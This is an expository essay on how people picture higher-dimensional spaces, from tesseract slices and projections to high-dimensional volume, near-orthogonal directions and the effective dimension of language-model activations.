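The counts give the number of parts in a tesseract but not how they fit together. Slices, projections and unfolded models all help show this, but each leaves out something different.

The shape of a slice depends heavily on its direction. If a tesseract crosses our space with one of its cubes facing us, a cube appears suddenly, stays the same for a while and vanishes. If it arrives corner first, the slice begins as a point and grows into a tetrahedron, with one face for each of the four cubes that meet at that corner. The tetrahedron then loses its corners, and halfway through, the slice is a regular octahedron. *Higher Dimensional Graphics* explains that each face of a slice lies in one of the tesseract's bounding cubes, so the octahedron's eight faces come from the eight cubes. The sequence then runs backwards.

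Each slice shows true lengths and angles, but only for what lies in that slice. A viewer can't tell from the octahedron alone that it came from a tesseract. Someone watching the whole sequence still has to work out which face of one slice continues into which face of the next.

A projection of a tesseract shows all 16 corners at once. The familiar picture of a small cube inside a larger one, with lines joining their corners, is a perspective view. The formula in Řada and Zamboj's *3-D Shadows of 4-D Algebraic Hypersurfaces in a 4-D Perspective* (2024) multiplies each of a point's coordinates except depth by d/(d − depth), where d is the viewer's distance from the space that holds the picture. For a tesseract 2 units wide, centred on that space and seen from 4 units away, the near cube is at depth 1 and is scaled by 4/3 to a width of about 2.67. The far cube, at depth −1, is scaled by 4/5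 to a width of 1.6. The other six cubes become the six blocks between them, each shaped like a pyramid with its top cut off.

The picture preserves how the parts of the tesseract connect, but not their sizes or right angles. It also makes the cubes overlap, so the large outer cube seems to contain the other seven, although no cube of a tesseract is inside another. When the tesseract rotates in a plane that includes the fourth axis, its cubes appear to turn inside out, but the tesseract stays rigid. Someone who learned about tesseracts only from this picture could easily think that the inner cube really is smaller.

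Unfolding a tesseract keeps each of its cubes at its true size and shape. A paper cube unfolds into a cross of six squares, and a tesseract unfolds into eight cubes, usually a column of four with four more attached around one of them. Each of the tesseract's 24 squares joins two cubes, but the unfolded model keeps only seven of those joins. The other 17 are cut, and whoever uses the model has to remember which exposed faces belong together. A paper cube loses only 7 of its 12 joins, and we have all seen one folded up. To fold the tesseract, we would have to turn the cubes into the fourth direction. They have room to turn because only three cubes meet around each edge, and their angles add up to 270 degrees, which leaves a gap of 90.

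These losses are different enough that a learner can use the three methods to correct one another. For instance, the unfolded model shows that the inner cube of the projection is full size, and the projection shows which cubes the unfolded model has separated.

### Where the analogy fails

Sometimes even careful use of pictures doesn't help, because the pattern doesn't continue in higher dimensions. There are infinitely many regular polygons in the plane, five regular solids in three dimensions, and six in four dimensions. *What's the pattern in this sequence?* explains that there are only three in five dimensions and in every higher dimension, although someone who knew only the counts for three and four dimensions might guess seven for five. *Beyond the fourth dimension* identifies these three as the counterparts of the tetrahedron, the cube and the octahedron. The sixth solid in four dimensions,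 whose cells are 24 octahedra, has no regular counterpart in any other dimension.

An inequality that goes back to Ludwig Schläfli, the Swiss mathematician who first found all six, shows why the number in four dimensions is so hard to guess. Suppose each face of a polytope has p sides, q faces meet at each corner of a cell, and r cells meet around each edge. The polytope can exist only if

sin(180°/p) × sin(180°/r) > cos(180°/q).

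For cubes, p is 4 and q is 3, so the right side is 0.5. With three cubes around each edge, the left side is about 0.61, and we get the tesseract. With four it is exactly 0.5, and the cubes fill ordinary space. With five it is about 0.42. These are Boole Stott's three cases of 4, 8 and 20 cubes at a corner. Eleven combinations of p, q and r use regular solids both for the cells and for the slices near the corners, but only six satisfy the inequality, some of them narrowly. For the polytope with 120 dodecahedra as cells, the left side is about 0.509 and the right side is 0.5. For the one with 24 octahedra, they are 0.75 and about 0.707. It is very hard to see how anyone could get such small differences from an analogy with three dimensions.

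Other failures come from matching an object with the wrong counterpart in the higher dimension. Two planes can meet at a single point in four dimensions, but not in three. A plane in three dimensions needs one equation, so two planes impose two conditions on three unknowns, which usually leaves a line. A plane in four dimensions needs two equations, so two planes impose four conditions on four unknowns, which usually leaves a point. The right counterpart of two planes crossing in our space is two three-dimensional spaces crossing in four dimensions. As the analogy suggests, these usually share a plane, which has one dimension less than they do.

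Knots are similar. A closed loop of string can stay knotted in three dimensions, but never in four. Suppose one strand passes 1 unit above another. You can shift a short piece of the upper strand 1 unit in the fourth direction, move it down until it is level with a point 1 unit below the lower strand, and shift it back. The strands stay at least 1 unit apart throughout, but the upper one ends up underneath. Enough of these changes turn any knot into a plain loop. A loop can't be knotted in a plane either, because no strand can pass over another. In four dimensions, a surface shaped like a sphere can still stay knotted. Concluding that knotting disappears there again makes the mistake of raising the dimension of the space without raising that of the object.

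The geometer H. S. M. Coxeter, who worked with Boole Stott from 1930 until her death in 1940, wrote in *Regular Polytopes* (1948) that only one or two people had ever learned to visualise four-dimensional solids as naturally as other people visualise three-dimensional ones. Boole Stott was presumably one of them. This was an expert's opinion, not a test result, and it is unclear how he could tell. He thought other people could acquire some facility by studying how things change from one dimension to two, from two to three, and so on. He recommended this intuitive approach for suggesting results, but warned that it could lead people astray unless they checked those results by algebra or derived them from axioms.

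## The view that pictures are useful when checked by calculation

Many mathematicians work the way Coxeter advises in spaces of a hundred or a million dimensions. They draw two or three dimensions, knowing that the drawing is wrong, and try to keep track of where. *Why do 3D mental pictures usually suffice for high-dimensional geometry?* quotes Ellenberg, who calls this the "dirty little secret" of advanced geometry. He finds such pictures "usually enough" but doesn't explain why, which is what the person who posted the passage wanted to know.

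### Saying "fourteen"

The best-known version of the method comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a great-grandson of Charles Howard Hinton. In the lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Geoffrey Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky tell students dealing with a 14-dimensional space to "visualize a 3-D space and say 'fourteen' to yourself very loudly", and add that everyone does it.

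They then apply the advice to the perceptron, an early and very simple neural network. A perceptron takes the dot product of its input vector and a weight vector, and outputs yes if the result is positive and no otherwise. With 14 weights, each setting of the weights is a point in a 14-dimensional space. Suppose the correct output for some training input x is yes. The weight vectors that give this output are those at less than 90 degrees to x, so they fill one side of a flat boundary through the origin. A second training input gives a second boundary. On the page, the boundaries are lines, and the weight vectors that classify both inputs correctly fill a wedge between them. The point halfway between two points in the wedge is also in the wedge, so the average of two such weight vectors should also classify both inputs correctly.

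A one-line calculation confirms that this is correct in 14 dimensions. If v and w are good, their dot products with x, v·x and w·x, are both positive. The dot product of x with the average of v and w is (v·x + w·x)/2, which is also positive.

### Any four points fit in three dimensions

The picture works because the argument involves only four points at a time: the origin, x, v and w. In a space of any dimension, four points lie in a three-dimensional flat space, because the arrows from one of them to the other three span at most three dimensions. A three-dimensional model can therefore show all the distances and angles among the four points exactly.

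Here are four points in ten dimensions and their positions in such a model.

| Point | In ten dimensions | In three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| C | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| D | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |

To find the right-hand column, we choose new axes, with the first along B. B has length 2, so it becomes (2, 0, 0). C's first new coordinate is its dot product with B divided by B's length, which is 2/2 = 1. C has length √5, so its second coordinate is √(5 − 1) = 2 by Pythagoras' theorem. D's first coordinate is also 2/2 = 1. The dot product of C and D is 1 and doesn't change with the axes, so D's second coordinate must be 0. D also has length √5, so its third coordinate is 2.

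The distances in the model match those in ten dimensions. C and D differ by 1 in eight of their ten coordinates, so they are √8 apart. In the model, their coordinates differ by 0, 2 and 2, which also gives √8. A and B are 2 apart in both versions, and the other four pairs are √5 apart in both. The angles match too, because the three sides of a triangle determine its angles.

This largely explains Ellenberg's "usually enough", since much of geometry concerns only a few points at a time. *11. Why the First “High Dimension” is Six or Maybe Five* (2025) gives a similar reason, that rotations always happen in a plane, but this is true only of the simplest rotations. In four dimensions a body can turn in two perpendicular planes at once, leaving only its centre in place, and a flat picture then shows half of the movement.

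An exact picture can also refute a plausible claim. When a perceptron wrongly answers no to x, the learning rule adds x to its weights. Hinton and colleagues begin with the "hopeful claim" that correcting a mistake always moves the weights closer to every good weight vector. Suppose x is (0, 2), the current weights are (1, −0.2), and (1, 0.2) is a good weight vector. The two weight vectors are 0.4 apart. Adding x overshoots, moving the weights to (1, 1.8), which is 1.6 from the good vector. Drawing these vectors shows that the claim is false, and adding twelve zeros to each one gives a counterexample in 14 dimensions.

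The lecturers repair the claim by considering only good weight vectors v whose distance from the boundary is at least |x|, the length of x. Adding x to the current weight vector w changes its squared distance to v by |x|² + 2(w·x) − 2(v·x). Because the perceptron answered no, w·x is at most zero, and because v is far enough from the boundary, v·x is at least |x|². The squared distance therefore falls by at least |x|² with every mistake. If any such v exists, the perceptron makes only finitely many mistakes before it gets all the training inputs right.

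### A fifth point

A three-dimensional picture usually can't preserve all the distances between five points. *High-Dimensional Convex Geometry* defines a k-dimensional simplex as the shape with k + 1 corners, so five points in general position are the corners of a four-dimensional simplex. For example, five points in ten dimensions that each have a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere are all √2 apart. In three dimensions, four points can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but a fifth can't be added. The only point equally far from all four corners is the centre, which is only about 0.61 of an edge from each.

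The problem gets worse with more points. Five points have ten distances among them. A three-dimensional model of them has 15 coordinates, but six of those only fix the model's position and orientation, which leaves nine to adjust. A hundred points have 4,950 distances, but the model has only 294 numbers to adjust.

Even for four points, the guarantee is only that we can draw distances we already know. It doesn't help us guess the distances between points chosen at random, or how much of a space's volume lies near them. The perceptron's wedge is misleading in this way. Suppose we choose the directions of ten training inputs at random and decide each correct answer by tossing a coin. With two weights, as in the drawing, the chance that any weight vector gets all ten right is about 2 per cent. With 14 weights it is practically certain, because ten equations in 14 unknowns almost always have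 a solution, so we can find weights that give all ten dot products the right sign. Hinton and colleagues do warn that going from 13 dimensions to 14 adds as much complexity as going from two to three.

### Using several pictures

A different kind of picture may work better for questions about typical points. *Intuitive crutches for higher dimensional thinking*, a discussion on the mathematics site MathOverflow that 임은천 copied to a blog in 2015, starts from a joke in which a mathematician says it's easy to picture four dimensions by imagining n dimensions and then setting n equal to 4. The mathematician Terence Tao replied that he couldn't help much with topology, the study of properties that stretching doesn't change, but that there are many ways to think about high-dimensional vector spaces without visualising more than three dimensions.

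His main suggestion is to treat each point as the state of something with many parts, such as a sound wave, a box of gas or a population of voters. Moving through the space then means altering the sound or changing some votes. Ideas such as distance and orthogonality have natural meanings in some of these examples, but not all.

Tao uses this approach to explain why most of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. If we think of a point's coordinates as the results of many random trials, its squared distance from the centre is the sum of the squared results. The law of large numbers says that the average of many independent trials is usually close to its expected value, so most points are about equally far from the centre. The coordinates of a random point in a ball aren't quite independent, but in high dimensions they are close enough. This intuition comes from experience with chance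 rather than with shapes, and Tao says that merging it with spatial intuition takes theory and practice.

In an interview for Web of Stories, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky recalls a similar lesson from his time as a student. He asked the mathematician Andrew Gleason how he thought of a high-dimensional space, and Gleason said there were a lot of ways. One was to think of a bunch of vectors and remember that each is at right angles to all the others. Nobody can draw more than three such vectors correctly, so anyone using this picture has to remember the right angles it can't show.

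### Drawings that are wrong on purpose

Vitali Milman, a mathematician who studies high-dimensional convex bodies, deliberately draws them with the wrong shape. A body is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ball and a cube are convex but a star is not. Milman draws convex bodies as a round core with long spikes whose sides curve inwards, which is not a convex shape.

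He does this to get the volume right. Consider a cone in ten dimensions that narrows from a nine-dimensional base to a point. Halfway up, a slice parallel to the base is half as wide in each of nine directions, so it has (1/2)⁹ = 1/512 of the base's volume. The top half of the cone contains only 1/1,024 of the cone's volume. An ordinary drawing of a cone is a triangle, whose top half has a quarter of the area. For area on the page to match volume in the space, the drawing must be 1/512 as wide at half height as at the bottom, so its straight sides become inward curves. The corners of many high-dimensional bodies thin out like this, so they reach far from the centre but hold very little of the volume.

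Someone looking at Milman's drawing will correctly expect a random point to land in the core. But in the drawing, a straight line between the tips of two spikes passes outside the body. The real body is convex, so the line stays inside it, and the viewer has to remember this separately.

*Spikey Spheres* recommends thinking of even a high-dimensional sphere as spiky, in some ways and for some purposes. This picture is riskier, because every point of a sphere is the same distance from the centre, so a sphere has no actual spikes. It is useful mainly as a reminder that a cap cut from a high-dimensional ball contains a very small share of the ball's volume.

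### Discovering a truth and justifying it

In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto notes that philosophers who write about visual thinking mostly discuss whether diagrams can be part of a proof. He separates discovering a truth from justifying it. In his sense, people discover a truth when they come to believe it for themselves, in a reliable way and without being irrational, even if they can't prove it. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) also discusses his case for visual mathematics.

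One of his examples is a square with a smaller, tilted square inside it, whose corners are the midpoints of the larger square's sides. A person who has never seen a proof can imagine folding the four outer triangles inwards and see that they exactly cover the tilted square, which must therefore have half the area of the larger one.

Pictures are less reliable in high dimensions. Folding the corners of a square in to its centre shows that the smaller square made by joining the midpoints of the sides has half the area. The same construction in a cube joins the centres of the faces to make an octahedron, which has a sixth of the cube's volume. In n dimensions the fraction is 1/(1 × 2 × ... × n), which for ten dimensions is less than one in three million. So the folding picture leads to knowledge about squares, but someone who extended "half" to other dimensions would be wrong. Calculation therefore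 justifies individual results and also shows which questions a picture is reliable for. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether someone who trusted the picture discovered something or just got lucky.

The work of the mathematician William Thurston illustrates the difference. In *How to see 3-manifolds*, Thurston (1998) wanted to train people to see spaces that look like ordinary space in any small region but may be curved and connect up differently as a whole. He had conjectured that all such spaces are made of pieces with a few standard geometries. In 1998 he called this "a safe working hypothesis", citing many tested examples and proofs of several broad cases, but said that no one could be certain of it without a proof. Grigori Perelman proved it a few years later. These spaces are three-dimensional, so Thurston's success is only indirect evidence about pictures of high-dimensional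 ones.

Mathematicians don't agree on how much a picture can justify. Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says?* describes a study in which professors judged inferences from graphs in an undergraduate class. Very few accepted metrical inferences, such as reading off exactly where a curve crosses zero, which a slight distortion of the graph could spoil. A little more than half accepted non-metrical ones, such as inferring that a curve that always rises can't cross zero twice. Milman's drawings call for the opposite preference, because their areas are meaningful but they misrepresent whether the outline bends inwards.

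### How much work does the imagery do?

A sceptic can object that the experts are wrong about how they think. After decades of calculating, they may know the right answers from practice with symbols but credit the accompanying pictures. Hanna and Larvor point out that people who are very good at something can misunderstand how they do it, and that they often disagree with one another. When 109 mathematicians judged a short calculus proof, 27 per cent called it valid and 73 per cent invalid. If experts disagree about whether a proof is valid, one expert's account of his own imagination is weak evidence.

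Even ordinary mental images may be less like pictures than they seem. In a talk published by the US National Science Foundation, the speaker asks the audience to imagine a cube tilted until one corner is directly above the opposite one, and then to point to the other corners. Most people point to four places, but there are six other corners, three a third of the way up and three two thirds of the way up. People who could inspect an image of the cube would presumably count six. The mistake fits the theory that a mental image is more like a structured description. Geoffrey Hinton explains in a paper on imagery that other researchers disputed this theory and argued for something more like a picture.

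William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, partly concedes the point about practice. He says his intuition for the spaces he studied took years to build, along with a repertoire of constructions, examples and proofs. But he thinks the mind has several separate facilities, including language, spatial sense and logic, that work loosely together. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a single one responsible. He also thinks people are bad at turning what they imagine back into drawings, so mathematicians have "fewer and poorer figures" in their papers than in their heads. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article provoked his essay, answered in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be very careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others.

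Jaffe and Quinn are right about that, but a better reply to the sceptic is the drawing that refutes the hopeful claim about perceptrons. It is on paper, so a student without long practice in 14-dimensional algebra can follow it and check the numbers. It would help even if Geoffrey Hinton had never formed a mental image. The case for pictures is therefore stronger for drawings that other people can check than for mental images that only one person can see.

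## The view that three-dimensional expectations mislead in high dimensions

A three-dimensional drawing can show any four points exactly, but many questions about high-dimensional spaces concern volumes or where random points tend to lie. People who expect a hundred dimensions to behave like three often get the answers wrong by enormous factors. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues wrote in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1998) that geometric intuition based on one, two and three dimensions "fails us at an alarming rate". The main results behind this view have short proofs that leave little to dispute, but people disagree about whether anyone can learn better expectations and how far the results apply to real data.

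### Where the volume goes

A disc that just fits inside a square fills 79 per cent of it, and a ball that just fits inside a cube fills 52 per cent. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives a formula for the volume of a ball in any number of dimensions. In an even number of dimensions, 2k, a ball of radius 1 has volume πᵏ/k!, where k! means 1 × 2 × ... × k. The cube around it has sides of length 2 and volume 4ᵏ, so the ball fills (π/4)ᵏ/k! of the cube. This is 0.25 per cent in ten dimensions and about 0.0000025 per cent in 20.

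To see why, we can choose a point in the cube at random. Each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and its square averages 1/3, so the squared distance from the centre averages d/3 in d dimensions. The point is inside the ball only if its squared distance is at most 1. In three dimensions the average is exactly 1, and about half of all points are inside the ball. In 20 dimensions the average is 6.7, and hardly any points are inside.

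The rest of the volume lies towards the corners, which get further from the cube's centre as dimensions are added, while the centres of the faces stay at the same distance. Luisto compares the result to a hedgehog. In 768 dimensions, opposite corners of a cube with sides of length 1 are about 27.7 apart, but neighbouring corners are still only 1 apart.

A ball's volume also concentrates near its surface as the number of dimensions grows. Shrinking the radius by 1 per cent multiplies the volume by 0.99 once for each dimension. In three dimensions that leaves 97 per cent, so the outer 1 per cent of the radius holds 3 per cent of the volume. In 1,000 dimensions it leaves about 0.004 per cent, so the outer 1 per cent of the radius holds over 99.99 per cent.

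Luisto adds that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever we put the poles. A random point on the surface is therefore likely to be close to zero on any axis we pick, which seems to contradict this picture of points far from the middle. The squares of the point's coordinates have to add up to 1, so with 256 coordinates, a typical one is only about 1/16. Together, 256 squares of that size are still enough to put the point a full unit from the centre.

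### A ball that sticks out of its box

A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 4 is centred on the origin and has a ball of radius 1 in each corner. The centres of these balls are at (±1, ±1, ..., ±1), and each ball touches the nearby faces and its neighbours. Another ball, centred on the origin, is just large enough to touch all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, each corner ball's centre is √d from the origin. The nearest point on its surface is 1 unit closer, so the middle ball has radius √d − 1.

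In three dimensions the middle ball is small, with a radius of 0.73. In four it is as large as the corner balls. In nine its radius is 2, so it touches the faces of the cube, and from ten dimensions on it sticks out of the cube, although the corner balls around it are all still inside.

This is possible because every coordinate adds to the distance to a corner ball, while the distance to the centre of a face involves only one coordinate. The middle ball sticks out through the faces, where no corner balls are in the way. In ten dimensions its volume is about 0.5 per cent of the cube's, but from 1,206 dimensions on it is larger than the cube's.

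| Dimensions | Share of a cube filled by the largest ball inside it | Share of a ball's volume in the outer 1% of its radius | Radius of the middle ball | Typical size of the cosine between random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 3% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 10% | 2.16 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 18% | 3.47 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 63% | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁸⁷ | 99.996% | 30.6 | 0.03 |

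### Room for near-orthogonal directions

The last column of the table also has a short derivation. For two random directions, we can choose axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. If the second direction has length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is its first coordinate. The average cosine is zero because positive and negative values are equally likely. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine, which measures its typical distance from the average, is therefore 1/√d.

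In three dimensions every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely, for the same reason that Alexandria's strips of the sphere all had equal areas. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than one degree away from a right angle. McCormick, in *Reading and Writing with Projections*, generated two random vectors of this length and got a cosine of −0.017. (*Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) gives the spread as 1/n, but that is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In 500 dimensions the difference is between 0.002 and 0.045.)

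A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but allowing a small error makes room for more. In four dimensions, we can take the four axes and add (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The added directions are orthogonal to one another, but each is at 60° or 120° to every axis (a cosine of ±1/2), which is far from a right angle. The same construction works whenever d is a power of two, and the cosines with the axes are then ±1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions it gives 8,192 directions, with every pair within one degree of a right angle.

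Choosing directions at random gives far more. Suppose we accept any cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, or angles from about 84 to 96 degrees. By a standard bound, two random directions fall outside this range with a probability of at most 2e^(−d/200). In 4,096 dimensions, this bound is about one in 390 million. If we draw 390 million directions, we expect fewer than 200 million pairs outside the range. We can remove one direction from each of those pairs and still expect at least 190 million to remain, all near-orthogonal to one another.

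The number of directions grows exponentially with d, but the growth starts slowly. In 768 dimensions, the same argument yields only about a dozen directions, though the axes alone provide 768. Luisto finds a similar weakness in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions. Applied directly, the lemma guarantees only 13 directions in 768 dimensions, even if we accept cosines up to 1/3. Luisto's computer searches suggest that between a thousand and a hundred thousand are possible with cosines up to 0.1.

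Having room for many directions also doesn't mean a network can use them all at once. If a network stores a number along each direction, it can read one back with a dot product, but the other stored numbers add errors. McCormick stores three loudspeaker settings in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. The settings 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 come back as 0.35, −0.1 and −0.25. More dimensions help, but only if few of the directions are in use. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, storing 40 numbers of size 1 gives a typical error of about √(40/4,096), or 0.1, while storing 4,000 gives an error of about 1, as large as the numbers stored.

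*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that the existence of all these directions doesn't prove that a trained model uses them. *Representational Capacity* (2026) offers some evidence that models do. Researchers extracted millions of features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, whose vectors have far fewer dimensions than that. So many directions can't all be orthogonal, but they needn't be nearly orthogonal either, as McCormick's three directions in a plane show.

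### When near and far become alike

Many programs represent items as vectors and look for the stored item most similar to a new one by finding the nearest vector. Beyer and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the nearest item in a high-dimensional space is almost as far away as the farthest.

If the coordinates of two points are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the squared difference between them along each dimension averages 1/6 and has a variance of 7/180. In d dimensions, the squared distance between the points is the sum of d of these squared differences, so it averages d/6 and has a variance of 7d/180. If we divide the squared distance by its average, the variance becomes (7d/180)/(d/6)² = 1.4/d, which shrinks towards zero as d increases.

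The theorem requires this to happen for the distance or for some fixed power of it, and the number of points to stay fixed as the number of dimensions grows. Then, for any margin we choose, say 1 per cent, with enough dimensions the farthest point is almost certain to be no more than that much farther away than the nearest.

The distances become more alike only relative to their average. In this example, their standard deviation stays at about 0.24 as the number of dimensions grows, while the average rises from 0.66 in three dimensions to 12.9 in 1,000.

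Beyer and colleagues also ran simulations with a million points. In one dimension, the farthest point was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest. By 20 dimensions, it was only four times as far. The results were almost the same when each coordinate depended partly on the one before it.

Other kinds of data don't meet the condition. If all the coordinates of each point are equal, the points lie on a diagonal line, and finding the nearest one is a one-dimensional problem no matter how many coordinates there are. Points scattered over a plane inside a 100-dimensional space behaved like points in a plane. Clusters also help if the new point falls inside one, because it is then much closer to the points in that cluster than to any others.

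A real collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers, fell in between. For 15 per cent of searches, at least half the collection was no more than three times as far away as the nearest image. That is much less contrast between near and far than people would expect from two or three dimensions, and it limits what a flat map of such data can preserve.

### Learning better expectations

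Luisto mentions the view that the low dimensions are the strange ones, with knots as one example. *Why the First "High Dimension" is Six or Maybe Five* places the boundary between low and high dimensions at five or six, using the example of two flat discs with their centres close together and their tilts chosen at random. The discs nearly always meet in three or four dimensions, rarely in five, and practically never in six. The post's warning not to cling to low-dimensional intuitions past that point is good advice, but it doesn't explain what to expect instead.

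Terence Tao's suggestion to treat coordinates as the results of many independent trials is more useful. He used the law of large numbers to explain why most of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The same law applies to squared distances, so random points should lie at similar distances from one another.

Angles depend on a second fact about sums. A sum of d numbers of about size 1 with random signs is usually only about √d in size, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The dot product of two random vectors is a sum of this kind. Each vector has length about √d, so dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths, about d, gives a cosine of about 1/√d.

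Thinking about sums counts as working intuition only if it gives correct answers to new questions. Suppose we choose three points at random in 1,000 dimensions and ask what shape of triangle they form. In three dimensions, it could be almost any shape. Someone thinking about sums would correctly expect the three sides to be nearly equal in 1,000 dimensions. If the coordinates are random numbers between 0 and 1, the angles are typically within a degree or two of 60. Similar reasoning leads people to expect that most flat spots on a high-dimensional surface are saddle points, which rise in some directions and fall in others.

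Drawing random directions works much less well for finding out what is possible than what is typical. In 768 dimensions, random draws suggested that about a dozen directions could be nearly orthogonal to one another, but careful placement gives at least 768. Someone who relied on random draws would underestimate the number by a factor of more than 60, even after correcting their three-dimensional expectations.

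So people can plausibly learn corrected intuitions about typical lengths, distances and angles when there are many roughly independent coordinates. The reports from Tao and Gleason are weak evidence about how well other people would do, and testing students who had just learned these two facts about sums would be more informative.

### Points that aren't evenly spread

This view is limited mainly because most of its results assume that points are spread evenly, or nearly evenly, in all directions. Real data are often spread much less evenly, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*.

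Trained networks don't place their vectors at random. Luisto compared the vectors that language models assign to fragments of text before any processing. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each vector has 768 numbers, and the average cosine between two vectors is 0.27. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the cosines would average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.036.

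This counts against the claim in *Epistemology of Generative AI* that a high-dimensional space keeps concepts apart by default, so that a model doesn't have to learn to separate them. Overlap can also be useful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions for related features overlap in ways that reflect their meanings.

We can measure how evenly the points are spread by computing their effective dimension. First, subtract the average of all the points, so that the data are centred on the origin. Then use PCA, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. If the variances along these directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, one common definition of effective dimension, the participation ratio, is

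(λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ... + λ_d²).

This equals d if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the points lie on a line (Oskin, 2026, *Off-Axis, On Purpose*).

For example, take the six points (±2, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1). Their average is the origin, and their variances along the three axes are 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The variances add up to 2, and their squares also add up to 2 (16/9 + 1/9 + 1/9). The effective dimension is therefore 2²/2 = 2, although the points need three coordinates.

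The effective dimension can replace d in some of the earlier results. If the points follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the typical cosine between two of them, measured from the average point, is about 1 divided by the square root of the effective dimension. The variance in Beyer and colleagues' condition, calculated for squared distances, is 2 divided by the effective dimension. So a cloud of points in 5,000 dimensions with an effective dimension of 20 may have distances and angles much like those of a cloud spread equally in all directions in 20 dimensions.

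But data can have a low effective dimension and still have much of its variance spread over many directions. If one direction has a variance of 1,000 and 999 others have a variance of 1 each, the effective dimension is about 4, even though about half of the total variance lies in those 999 directions.

### Measurements on trained models

In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) measured the effective dimension of activation vectors in six language models as they processed Wikipedia text. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, has activation vectors of 3,584 numbers, but their effective dimension was 19 at the final layer and 1.02 at a middle layer, where almost all the variance was along a single line. If the final-layer vectors were roughly Gaussian, the typical cosine between two of them, measured from the average point, would be about 0.23, compared with 0.017 if they were spread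 evenly in all 3,584 dimensions.

The model's predictions depend on far more than 19 directions. Quemy compressed the final-layer vectors, had the model predict the next piece of text from them, and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between. Perplexity rose from 7.1 for the intact model to 219 when Quemy kept only the 32 directions with the most variance. Keeping perplexity within 5 per cent of the original took roughly 2,500 dimensions, about 71 per cent of the width, though a better compression method might need fewer.

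Quemy found that two directions carried 90 per cent of the variance at the final layer of the small version of GPT-2, but removing the variation along them barely worsened the model's performance on a sample passage. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that a model needed 96.9 per cent of the dimensions of the vectors passed between its layers to recover 99 per cent of the performance lost when those vectors were set to zero.

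Effective dimension also varies a lot between models of the same width, so width alone isn't enough to predict it. Oskin trained several models of the same general design and width as the small GPT-2 and found an effective dimension of about 10 in the middle layers and at least 70 at the last. Quemy's figure for GPT-2's last layer was 1.4. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) examined 18 larger models and found that the part of the activation most closely tied to the next prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, whatever the model's width. But Guda used simple prompts that called for one-word answers, and more varied text could give higher figures.

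Another way to estimate dimension is to compare each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly within small regions in k dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is 1/2ᵏ. This chance is one half in one dimension and about one in a million in 20, so the ratios of these distances indicate k. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to six models, and the estimated dimension was always far below the model's width. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak dimensions of about 19 to 22 in models with widths from 768 to 2,048.

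These estimates describe how the points spread at a particular scale, and other definitions of dimension give different answers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) proves that the set of activation vectors has topological dimension zero, because a model with a finite vocabulary can produce only countably many of them from finite texts. We can infer little about distances from this result. Beyer and colleagues had already noticed that the corners of a high-dimensional cube also form a set of dimension zero, yet random corners are among the worst cases for finding a meaningful nearest neighbour.

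Three-dimensional expectations are still unsafe at an effective dimension of 19. In Beyer and colleagues' simulations, the farthest point was already no more than four times as far away as the nearest by 20 dimensions. About 20 random draws are probably a better guide than three dimensions or 3,584 to typical distances between Qwen2.5-7B's final activation vectors, but 20 is far too low for judging how much of each vector the model can do without.

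## Do trained people represent four-dimensional space?

Henri Poincaré thought that someone who devoted a lifetime to it might learn to represent a fourth dimension. Psychologists have since used computer displays of four-dimensional mazes and shapes to test what people can learn in minutes, hours or weeks. Many participants have done far better than chance, but what they learned is disputed. Their success doesn't contradict Helmholtz, whose argument was about mental images, not correct answers.

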